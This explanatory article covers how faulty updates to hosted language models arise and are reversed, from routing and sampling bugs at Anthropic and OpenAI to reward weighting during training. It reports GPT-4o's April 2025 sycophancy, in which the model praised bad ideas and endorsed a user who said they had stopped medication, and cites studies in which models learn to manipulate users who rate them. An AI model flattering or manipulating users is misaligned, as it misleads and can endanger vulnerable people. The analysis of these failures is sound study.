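# Faulty updates to hosted language models, and how they are missed and reversed

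## How a change to a hosted model reaches its users

A hosted language model runs on its provider's servers. People use it through an app such as ChatGPT or through programs that call its programming interface (API), and the provider can change what they get without anyone installing anything. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic rolled out a new version of the software that runs its Claude models. For the next 56.5 hours, some users of Claude Opus 4.1 got weaker answers, malformed text or failed tool calls, according to a company notice that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). The model itself had not changed, and Anthropic then put the old software back.

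Engineers call an update a regression if it makes a service worse at something it used to do acceptably. Regressions have many chances to occur in hosted models because providers update them often. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Outsiders know about faulty updates mostly from what providers chose to publish afterward, so some are poorly documented.

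### The path of one message

When a programmer asks a coding assistant about a crashing script, the software around the model (the harness) combines the question with the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and perhaps the contents of a few files, then sends it all to the model. The harness resends the conversation each time because the model keeps nothing between requests. OpenAI's models give an application developer's instructions priority over a user's message, according to *Libraries*, an OpenAI guide for programmers, so one line added to those instructions can change every answer an app gives. The harness also sends settings, such as reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

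The package then goes to the provider's servers, where a router assigns it to a machine and sometimes also to a model. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT's router sent each prompt to one of four variants of the model, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT as Sam Altman admits bumpy*. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needs its own tuning, and tries to make the answers equally good on all of them, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

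On the server, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a number. The model uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program picks one token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, and adds it to the text. This process repeats for each token, so a 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Because the choice of tokens is random, a service that is working correctly can give two different answers to the same question.

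The finished answer passes back through the harness to the programmer's screen. In a coding assistant, though, the model often outputs a request to use a tool, such as one to open a file. The harness opens the file, appends the contents and sends everything again. One question can therefore lead to dozens of requests, and a fault anywhere along the path can affect any of them.

### The four layers

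A provider can change the weights, the inference software, the routing and hardware, or the harness and system prompt. Which users are exposed depends on which of these it changes.

A provider produces new weights by training a model further. When it installs them in a product, they reach everyone who uses that product. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

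The inference software includes the program that samples the tokens and the low-level code that does the arithmetic on the chips. A fault in this software affects any request handled by a machine running the bad version, whether the request came from a chat app or a company's own program. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024 because some of the low-level code gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics chips. A fault can be limited to certain hardware or to customers who bought access through certain channels. Two of the three faults in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) arose on Google's chips, and neither affected customers who bought Claude through other companies' cloud platforms.

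When routing is faulty, two people can ask the same thing at the same moment and only one of them gets a bad answer. In the remaining fault of the three, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. That August, OpenAI's switch for choosing between GPT-5's variants also broke for part of a day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result.

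A change to the harness or the system prompt affects only the products that use it. Providers make such changes deliberately and often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list one from January 2026, when the company rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes of this sort that damaged the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, and two related products in the spring of 2026. Customers who called the same models through the API were unaffected because their requests never passed through the altered software. A business that builds its own harness on the API therefore avoids faults in this layer but is still exposed to faults in the layers below.

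The main incidents, with the layer at fault in each, are these:

| Date | Provider and service | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| February 20–21, 2024 | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Inference software |
| April 24–29, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Weights |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 in ChatGPT | Routing |
| August 5–September 18, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Routing |
| August 25–September 2, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Inference software |
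| August 25–September 12, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably others | Inference software |
| March 4–April 20, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Code | Harness and system prompt |

### What counts as a regression

Only some complaints about hosted models concern regressions. Others concern outages, in which requests fail and users get no answer. Outages are easy to detect because software can count the errors. On June 16, 2026, about one request in ten to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed with an error. The errors began at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic had a public notice up by 17:29, according to the log in its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). In a regression, the server returns a complete and readable answer and the monitoring system logs a success, so somebody has to judge the content to find out that it is worse.

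A provider may also deliberately give up some quality for speed. In one of the three Claude Code changes, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits, knowing from its own tests that the results would be slightly weaker, and told users so in the program. Users may be unable to distinguish the effect from a bug, but the remedy is different. Engineers have to find a bug before they can fix it, whereas a provider can undo a deliberate change once it reconsiders. Anthropic did reconsider, and called the change "the wrong tradeoff." It had said in its 2025 postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but that statement does not rule out lowering a default to shorten users' waits.

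Users sometimes think a model has got worse when nothing has changed. Willison thought the August 2025 notice worth recording because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded. Some of them arise because a model's answers are drawn at random. Someone who gets a good answer on Monday and a poor one to the same question on Thursday has seen only two draws, possibly from identical software, which is too little evidence to conclude that the model has changed. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff could not at first distinguish the early reports about Claude Code, which proved correct, from the usual complaints.

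### Gradual rollout, rollback and snapshots

Providers have two standard ways to limit the harm from a bad change. One is gradual rollout, in which a small share of users or servers gets the new version first, and the share grows as long as nothing goes wrong. If staff spot a fault when 1% of users have the new version, they can stop the rollout before the fault reaches the other 99%.

A staged rollout only works if the fault shows up while the update is at 1% of users. Google's cloud division had a bad outage in 2025 after releasing new code one region at a time, as it was supposed to. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) also quoted, the faulty code could not run until someone made a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. A rollout must also be slow enough for evidence of a fault to emerge before everyone has the update. OpenAI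 released its April 2025 update to all users between a Thursday and a Friday, but was not sure that something was wrong until Sunday.

A provider can also roll back a change, which means putting an earlier version back into service. This can be quick for a few lines of system prompt, but it is slower for the weights of a model with ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o without destabilizing the service. The provider also has to know which change to undo.

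Developers can guard against model changes by requesting a snapshot by name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. A snapshot is a dated version of a model whose weights the provider promises not to change. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers keep any application with real users on one snapshot, because even snapshots from the same family can respond differently to the same prompt.

A snapshot guards against changes to an alias, which is a name that the provider can point at a different model. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, for instance, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`. If a provider points an alias at newer weights, every program that uses the alias suddenly gets a new model. A name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. For Anthropic's older models, a name without a date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, is an alias for the latest dated version. From the 4.6 generation on,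 a name without a date is itself the snapshot, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* corrects "a common misconception" about this. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI used the single name GPT-4o for successive versions.

A snapshot fixes only the model's weights. The server uses the weights and the text that the harness sends to compute a list of probabilities, and the selection program draws the next token from that list. The text, the code that computes the probabilities on a particular chip, and the code that draws the token can all still change. Suppose the weights give "Paris" a probability of 97% as the next word and "Lyon" 1%. If a bug in the selection program drops "Paris," the first entry, from the list, the user may well read "Lyon," and inspecting the weights would not reveal the error.

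This is how the quality of Opus 4.1's responses could decline for two and a half days while its weights stayed the same. Developers who had followed all the advice and tied their applications to the snapshot had no protection. In September 2025, Anthropic's *All models* still stated that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and did not change, so developers could rely on stable performance. The weights were indeed identical and unchanging, but that did not guarantee stable performance. Anthropic's later documentation explains that the weights stay fixed for a given name, while the router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can all change. Anthropic now tells developers that if a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. It also calls the resulting differences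 "minor," which is presumably right in the usual case but was wrong in August 2025.

### How many people a fault reaches

One company runs a hosted model for all its users, so none of them can decline a change to it. But the share of users who get worse answers after a faulty change has varied widely.

The best figures are for the Claude routing fault, which affected a different share of requests on different platforms. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for renting models, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests, according to a line from Anthropic's postmortem that a Claude user on Vertex quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News. That user had never noticed a decline. On Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent, the share peaked at 0.18% of requests for Sonnet 4. Elsewhere it began at about 0.8% and rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

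Anthropic also reported that roughly 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This figure is higher than the share of requests misrouted mostly because each user sends many requests. If each request has an independent chance *p* of being misrouted, a user who sends *n* requests has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of having at least one misrouted. With *p* at 0.8%, that chance reaches 30% after 45 requests, which a coding assistant can send in an afternoon. With *p* at 16%, two requests are almost enough. In reality the chances were not independent, because a conversation that had gone to the wrong server tended to stay there. Fewer people therefore got bad answers than the formula implies, but those who did got more of them. While still investigating, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025) that the bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet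 4 requests. That was a fair description of requests for most of the period, but heavy users of Claude Code could learn very little from it about their own odds.

The GPT-4o update is an extreme case because, after OpenAI finished the rollout, the new weights produced essentially every GPT-4o answer in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many of those answers were worse than the old weights would have produced. It also did not publish the share of answers affected in February 2024, when ChatGPT produced nonsense.

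## Retraining that rewarded the wrong behavior

For each major update to a ChatGPT model, OpenAI trains the model to score well on several measures at once. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a measure of how much users liked an answer. The resulting model flattered users, praising bad ideas and agreeing with delusions.

### From base model to ChatGPT

A ChatGPT model begins as a base model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token. OpenAI then makes it into an assistant through post-training, a process the company described after the GPT-4o incident. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on prompts paired with ideal responses, written by people or existing models, so that it produces similar ones. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses to a prompt, software rates them, and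 the training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The ratings come from what OpenAI calls reward signals. Different signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. A program can check the answer to a sum but not whether users will like a new reply, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's reactions from past ones.

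OpenAI keeps trying new signals, and wrote that "each one has its quirks." A major update often contains many small training adjustments. Engineers test each adjustment separately, then combine the promising ones in a candidate model, which the company evaluates for launch.

### How a weight can tip the balance

When several signals rate the same response, the developer has to decide how much each one counts. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

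*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here each *r* is the response's score on one signal, each *w* is that signal's weight, and *R* is the total reward. OpenAI has not published its own formula, but it wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape how the model behaves.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one frank reply and one flattering reply. The numbers that follow are illustrative. A primary signal, which measures the quality of the advice, gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.6. A second signal, which predicts user approval, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

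- frank reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply wins once *w* is greater than one third.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Approval can decide the result with well under half the weight because the replies differ by 0.4 on approval and only 0.2 on quality. The primary signal still scores the frank reply higher, but it no longer has enough weight to offset the difference in approval.

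The same arithmetic shows how two adjustments can each pass testing alone but fail when combined. Suppose one team moves 0.2 of the weight from the primary signal to predicted approval, and another team moves 0.2 to a different signal that gives these two replies the same scores as predicted approval does. With either change alone, the frank reply wins 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the primary signal keeps only 0.6 of the weight, and the flattering reply wins 0.72 to 0.68.

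Training can turn a lead as small as 0.04 into a large change in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a standard idealization in which training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is the response's reward and β is how hard training pushes toward reward. If the model initially wrote only these two replies, equally often, it would end up writing the flattering one 60% of the time with β at 10 and 88% with β at 50.

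Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Shapira and colleagues studied one form of it, agreement with a user's false belief. They proved that gentle training makes such agreement more common if responses that agree earn more reward on average than those that correct the user. Under harder training, the average predicts the effect less reliably, because a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh it.

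They also measured how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. They could not test OpenAI's reward models, but their result suggests that a reward model can favor agreement on many questions before anyone adds a signal for user approval.

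Thumbs-up clicks may well be even more biased toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because people tend to approve of replies that share their mistaken beliefs. In ChatGPT, the person who clicks is normally the person who wrote the prompt, and they tend to click before acting on the advice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already listed this kind of short-sightedness as one reason not to trust user feedback. Its experiments, which used simulated users, suggested that a model could learn to manipulate people who reward bad behavior even if they were a very small share of all users.

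Meta has tried something close to the worked example on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would get a heart emoji. Users gave one to about one message in a thousand. The team then trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (They applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the arithmetic was not quite that of a weighted sum for each reply.)

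In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, hearts from users rose by 9.7% with the lower weight on the reward for hearts and by 28% with the higher one. Average helpfulness scores, measured before the trial, fell by 4% and 16%. The model's tone became more cheerful, and "bye" appeared in 2.8% of responses from the version with the largest reward for hearts, compared with 0.72% from the version with none. Users often give a heart at the end of a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the largest reward said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, so it could do little to penalize pleasant but false responses.

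Another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), relied mainly on trained annotators. In *CharacterFlywheel*, they found that signals from users of Meta's social chatbots stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and called using these signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Their own training still went wrong once, with the twelfth version of their chatbot. A reward model rated it above its predecessor in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement among real users fell. The team noticed that this version used far too many emojis.

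### What GPT-4o said to its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, which probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

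Users could not have guessed any of this from the release notes. On April 25, OpenAI told them that GPT-4o would choose better moments to save memories and be better at science and math problems. It also mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in guiding conversations.

People soon posted examples. Someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When another user proposed selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. A third asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled English, and the model estimated it at 130–145.

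Some replies were dangerous. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025) quotes ChatGPT telling someone, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The person had claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, whom they accused of sending radio signals through the walls. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that Reddit users compared similar replies congratulating people for giving up medication.

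The screenshots cannot show how often the model behaved this way, because people post the striking ones, and OpenAI published no rate. The person who wrote the radio-signals message was also only pretending to have delusions. Still, the screenshots fit OpenAI's own description of the fault, which said that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

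### Which change was to blame

OpenAI gave two explanations within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In the second, longer explanation, on May 2, OpenAI wrote that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the others. The company called this its "early assessment."

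The New York Times gave a simpler account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that teams at the company had reviewed the components of the update and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked.

The two accounts are similar because only the relative weights matter in a weighted sum, so putting too much weight on approval is the same as weakening the primary signal. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, also pointed to user feedback, telling Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

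The accounts differ on whether the other changes mattered. If the Times is right, OpenAI could have kept the work on memory and fresher data and just given less weight to the thumbs signal. If OpenAI is right, each change could have done well when tested separately, however careful the engineers were. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data, which is not a reward signal, would have weakened the primary reward signal.

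OpenAI could test which changes made the model sycophantic by retraining it several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version is. Neither of its explanations includes such results. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

ChatGPT's memory, which can store details about a user and bring them into later conversations, may have contributed. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) later tested how five models gave personal advice with and without context from two weeks of 38 people's real chatbot conversations. When the models had a memory profile of the user,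 overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems across five models and found that the models were more sycophantic with a memory system than when they simply read the earlier chats. Much of the increase came from the step in which the system extracts what to remember. These results don't prove that memory contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. Both papers studied how models use stored memories when they answer, whereas OpenAI had changed how it trained GPT-4o, and neither paper tested the April version.

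On April 28, while the flattering version was still in service, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched it with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects," VentureBeat reported. If so, some of the flattery came from the model's instructions rather than its weights. OpenAI's longer explanation mentions the system prompt only as something the company changed to reduce the harm.

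The flattery also seems to have started before April. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates," and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that these included the March version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the April one. If OpenAI first used the thumbs signal in April, that signal cannot have caused the flattery in March. But the signal may not have been entirely new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years, whereas the company's first explanation describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

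Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's chief executive for 72 hours in November 2023, thought the problem was wider than any one update. He called flattery the "inevitable result" of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, in which a provider gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update and tested a handful on users, and that the company launched the one users preferred. Choosing a version this way selects for approval even if the training does not reward it. A company can decline to launch the version users like best, so flattery is not inevitable, but the selection pushes in the same direction as the thumbs signal.

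### The goblins

Rewards that staff design can also reinforce the wrong behavior. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, mostly in metaphors, and the company eventually traced this to a reward for playfulness. The mentions were far less harmful than the flattery, but they increased over several months and across multiple models.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming, since a rare word can nearly triple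 in frequency and still be rare, and one "little goblin" in an answer may even be charming.

Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time staff looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy." Its system prompt described a playful and wise mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

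A model told to be playful will use more playful words, so the prompt alone might have explained this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses from the same task that did not. The reward signal that staff had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score the responses that mentioned the creatures higher.

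Because the responses came from the same tasks, the difference in scores cannot be due to some tasks tending to produce both goblins and high scores. The responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher for that reason. Training would still have reinforced the goblins, because they were in the responses that scored well. OpenAI did not explain why its reward signal gave higher scores to responses with creatures.

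The model also mentioned goblins in conversations where nobody had chosen Nerdy, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt. All the personalities run on the same weights, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they started from a much lower level without it.

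The habit could also pass from one model to the next. During reinforcement learning, the model writes many responses, and OpenAI reuses some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on examples that often mention goblins learns to mention them too, and its own responses may then become examples. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

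OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out data that contained creature words. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress mentions of goblins.

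GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins without a Nerdy prompt, which is good evidence that the habit was in the weights. This does not show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused responses. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without each of them and counting the mentions of goblins, but it reported no such experiment. It wrote only that the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. Even so, the company had identified a reward signal and measured how much it favored the unwanted words. It published no comparable measurement of the thumbs signal for GPT-4o.

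## Faults in how the next word is chosen

The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024 and two of the three Claude bugs of August 2025 came from the software that turns a model's output into tokens, whereas GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins because of its weights.

### From scores to a word

After reading the text so far, a model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. The inference software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula known as softmax:

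*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (*e*^(*z*₁/*T*) + *e*^(*z*₂/*T*) + … + *e*^(*z*ₙ/*T*))

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and *n* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. With *T* at 1, each extra point of score makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a lower one makes the most likely token more likely. With *T* at 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

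If the software drew each token at random according to these probabilities, the text would be poor. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, a 2019 paper on sampling from language models, attributes this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up too often. If the tail has 1% of the probability at each step, a 300-token answer has a 95% chance of including at least one of its tokens.

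Developers therefore cut off the tail before the draw. One method, top-k, keeps only the *k* likeliest tokens. The 2019 paper proposed another, top-p, which starts with the likeliest token and keeps adding the next until the probabilities sum to at least a threshold *P*. This leaves few candidates when the model is nearly certain and more when many words would do. For Claude, Anthropic usually sets the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999. After either cutoff, the discarded tokens have a probability of zero, and the software rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again:

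*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (sum of the probabilities of all the tokens kept)

Suppose the text so far is "The opposite of hot is" and the vocabulary has only five tokens, one of them a Thai greeting. The scores are invented. The software applies top-k with *k* = 4, then top-p with *P* = 0.99.

| Token | Score | Probability | After top-k | After top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 6 | 83.88% | 83.90% | 84.38% |
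| cool | 4 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.42% |
| mild | 3 | 4.18% | 4.18% | 4.20% |
| warm | 1 | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0 |
| สวัสดี ("hello") | −2 | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |

To make the draw, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and works down the last column. Any number up to 0.8438 gives "cold," and any number in the next 0.1142, such as 0.90, gives "cool." A bad choice also affects the words that follow, since the model has to continue from it.

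### ChatGPT's gibberish

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT users began to post answers that made no sense. One user asked for a fun fact about the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, and got an answer about "heroes with laugh lines that seep those dashing medleys into something." Another got a jazz recommendation followed by "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) included both examples, and an apology for the mistakes that itself contained the phrase "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type." 404 Media quoted an answer with the words "The 12th to the degree and the pool to the land."

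Many of these answers mixed English with Spanish and invented words. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* reports that some began normally and got worse as they went on. It also mentions a post reporting the problem in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies. This gradual decline would be expected because a model chooses each word based on the text so far, and after a few odd words, the most likely continuation is often nonsense too.

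OpenAI published an explanation of about a hundred words. It said that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose "slightly wrong numbers," which produced sequences of words that made no sense. The only technical detail OpenAI gave was that inference kernels, small programs that each do one part of the calculation, had produced wrong results on certain configurations of graphics chips (GPUs).

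OpenAI did not name the optimization, the kernels or the GPU configurations, and did not explain why the results were wrong. It is also unclear which step failed. Gizmodo took the "numbers" to be probabilities. If so, a kernel miscalculated the probabilities, and the software then drew from them correctly. But OpenAI had just used the word for the numbers that identify tokens. Taken literally, its explanation suggests that the probabilities could have been right and that the software returned the wrong token, perhaps number 5,001 instead of 5,000.

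The published answers do not settle whether the software returned wrong token numbers or worked from bad probabilities. Tokens with neighboring numbers are often unrelated, so if the software had returned the wrong number every time, the text would probably have been a jumble of fragments. Much of the gibberish was roughly grammatical, which fits bad probabilities better. But it also fits an occasional wrong number, because the model would have written a plausible continuation after each wrong token.

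At the time, outsiders guessed that OpenAI had set the temperature too high. Popular Science could not verify this, and OpenAI did not answer its questions about the cause. A high temperature does produce strange words. In the five-token example, before the cutoffs are applied, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of "cold" from 84% to 59% and makes the Thai greeting almost 40 times as likely, at about 1%. But a high temperature does not easily explain why ChatGPT kept repeating "Happy listening", since models usually get stuck in loops when there is too little randomness. OpenAI did not mention temperature in its explanation. A faulty kernel could produce both the strange words and the repetition, because wrong arithmetic can raise or lower any token's probability.

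### Thai characters in English answers

Anthropic described its bugs in much more detail. On August 25, 2025, it installed a faulty configuration on the servers that ran Claude on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Some users who asked a question in English then found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some who asked for code got obvious syntax errors. Anthropic gave the Thai greeting สวัสดี as an example of what users might have seen.

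The cause was an optimization, meant to make the servers faster, that occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. Top-k and top-p cannot stop such an error because they only remove tokens with low probabilities. If the fault raised the score of the Thai greeting in the example from −2 to 6, the greeting would be as likely as "cold," at about 46% each, and would pass both cutoffs. Top-k would even make matters slightly worse by removing "warm" to make room for the greeting.

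This bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It almost certainly caused the two and a half days of weaker Opus answers that Anthropic announced at the time, since the models and dates match. Anthropic did not name the optimization or explain how it changed the probabilities, so its account of this bug is only somewhat more specific than OpenAI's.

Claude's answers generally stayed coherent, whereas ChatGPT's had turned into nonsense. Anthropic noted that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that has written one Thai word in an English paragraph can go back to English. Such mistakes matter more in code, because one wrong character can stop a program from running.

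### Two number formats

The other bug sometimes removed the most likely token from the list. Its history is longer and began with a rounding problem that Anthropic noticed in December 2024.

Computers store fractions with a limited number of binary digits, or bits. Claude's probabilities involve two formats, the 32-bit fp32 and the 16-bit bf16. Both use one bit for the sign and eight for the power of two that sets the number's size, which leaves 23 bits for the digits in fp32 and seven in bf16. A tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, demonstrates the difference with the number 1.00390625, or 1 + 1/256. This number needs eight digits after the binary point, so fp32 can store it exactly but bf16 cannot.

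Developers accept the loss because bf16 takes half the memory of fp32 and chips can multiply bf16 numbers very quickly. On Google's TPUv5e chip, the matrix unit can do 197 trillion bf16 operations per second, while the vector processor, which does most other arithmetic, can do about 6 trillion per second in fp32 (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025, *Faster Approx. Top-K*).

Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighboring bf16 numbers are 1/512 apart, or about 0.00195. If one token has a probability of 0.4005 and another 0.4010, the nearest bf16 number to both is 205/512, or about 0.4004. A program that compares them in bf16 therefore sees a tie and may rank the first token higher. A program that compares them in fp32, where neighboring numbers in this range are about 0.00000003 apart, ranks the second token higher.

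Either choice would be harmless by itself, since the two tokens are almost equally likely. The trouble starts when one step of a program uses bf16 and the next uses fp32. Suppose the temperature is 0 and the software keeps only tokens whose probability is at least as high as the maximum. If it calculates the maximum in fp32, it gets 0.4010. If it then compares this with a list in bf16, the leading token has only 0.4004 and fails the test, even though the maximum was its own probability. (This is a simplified illustration, and Anthropic's code may have worked differently.)

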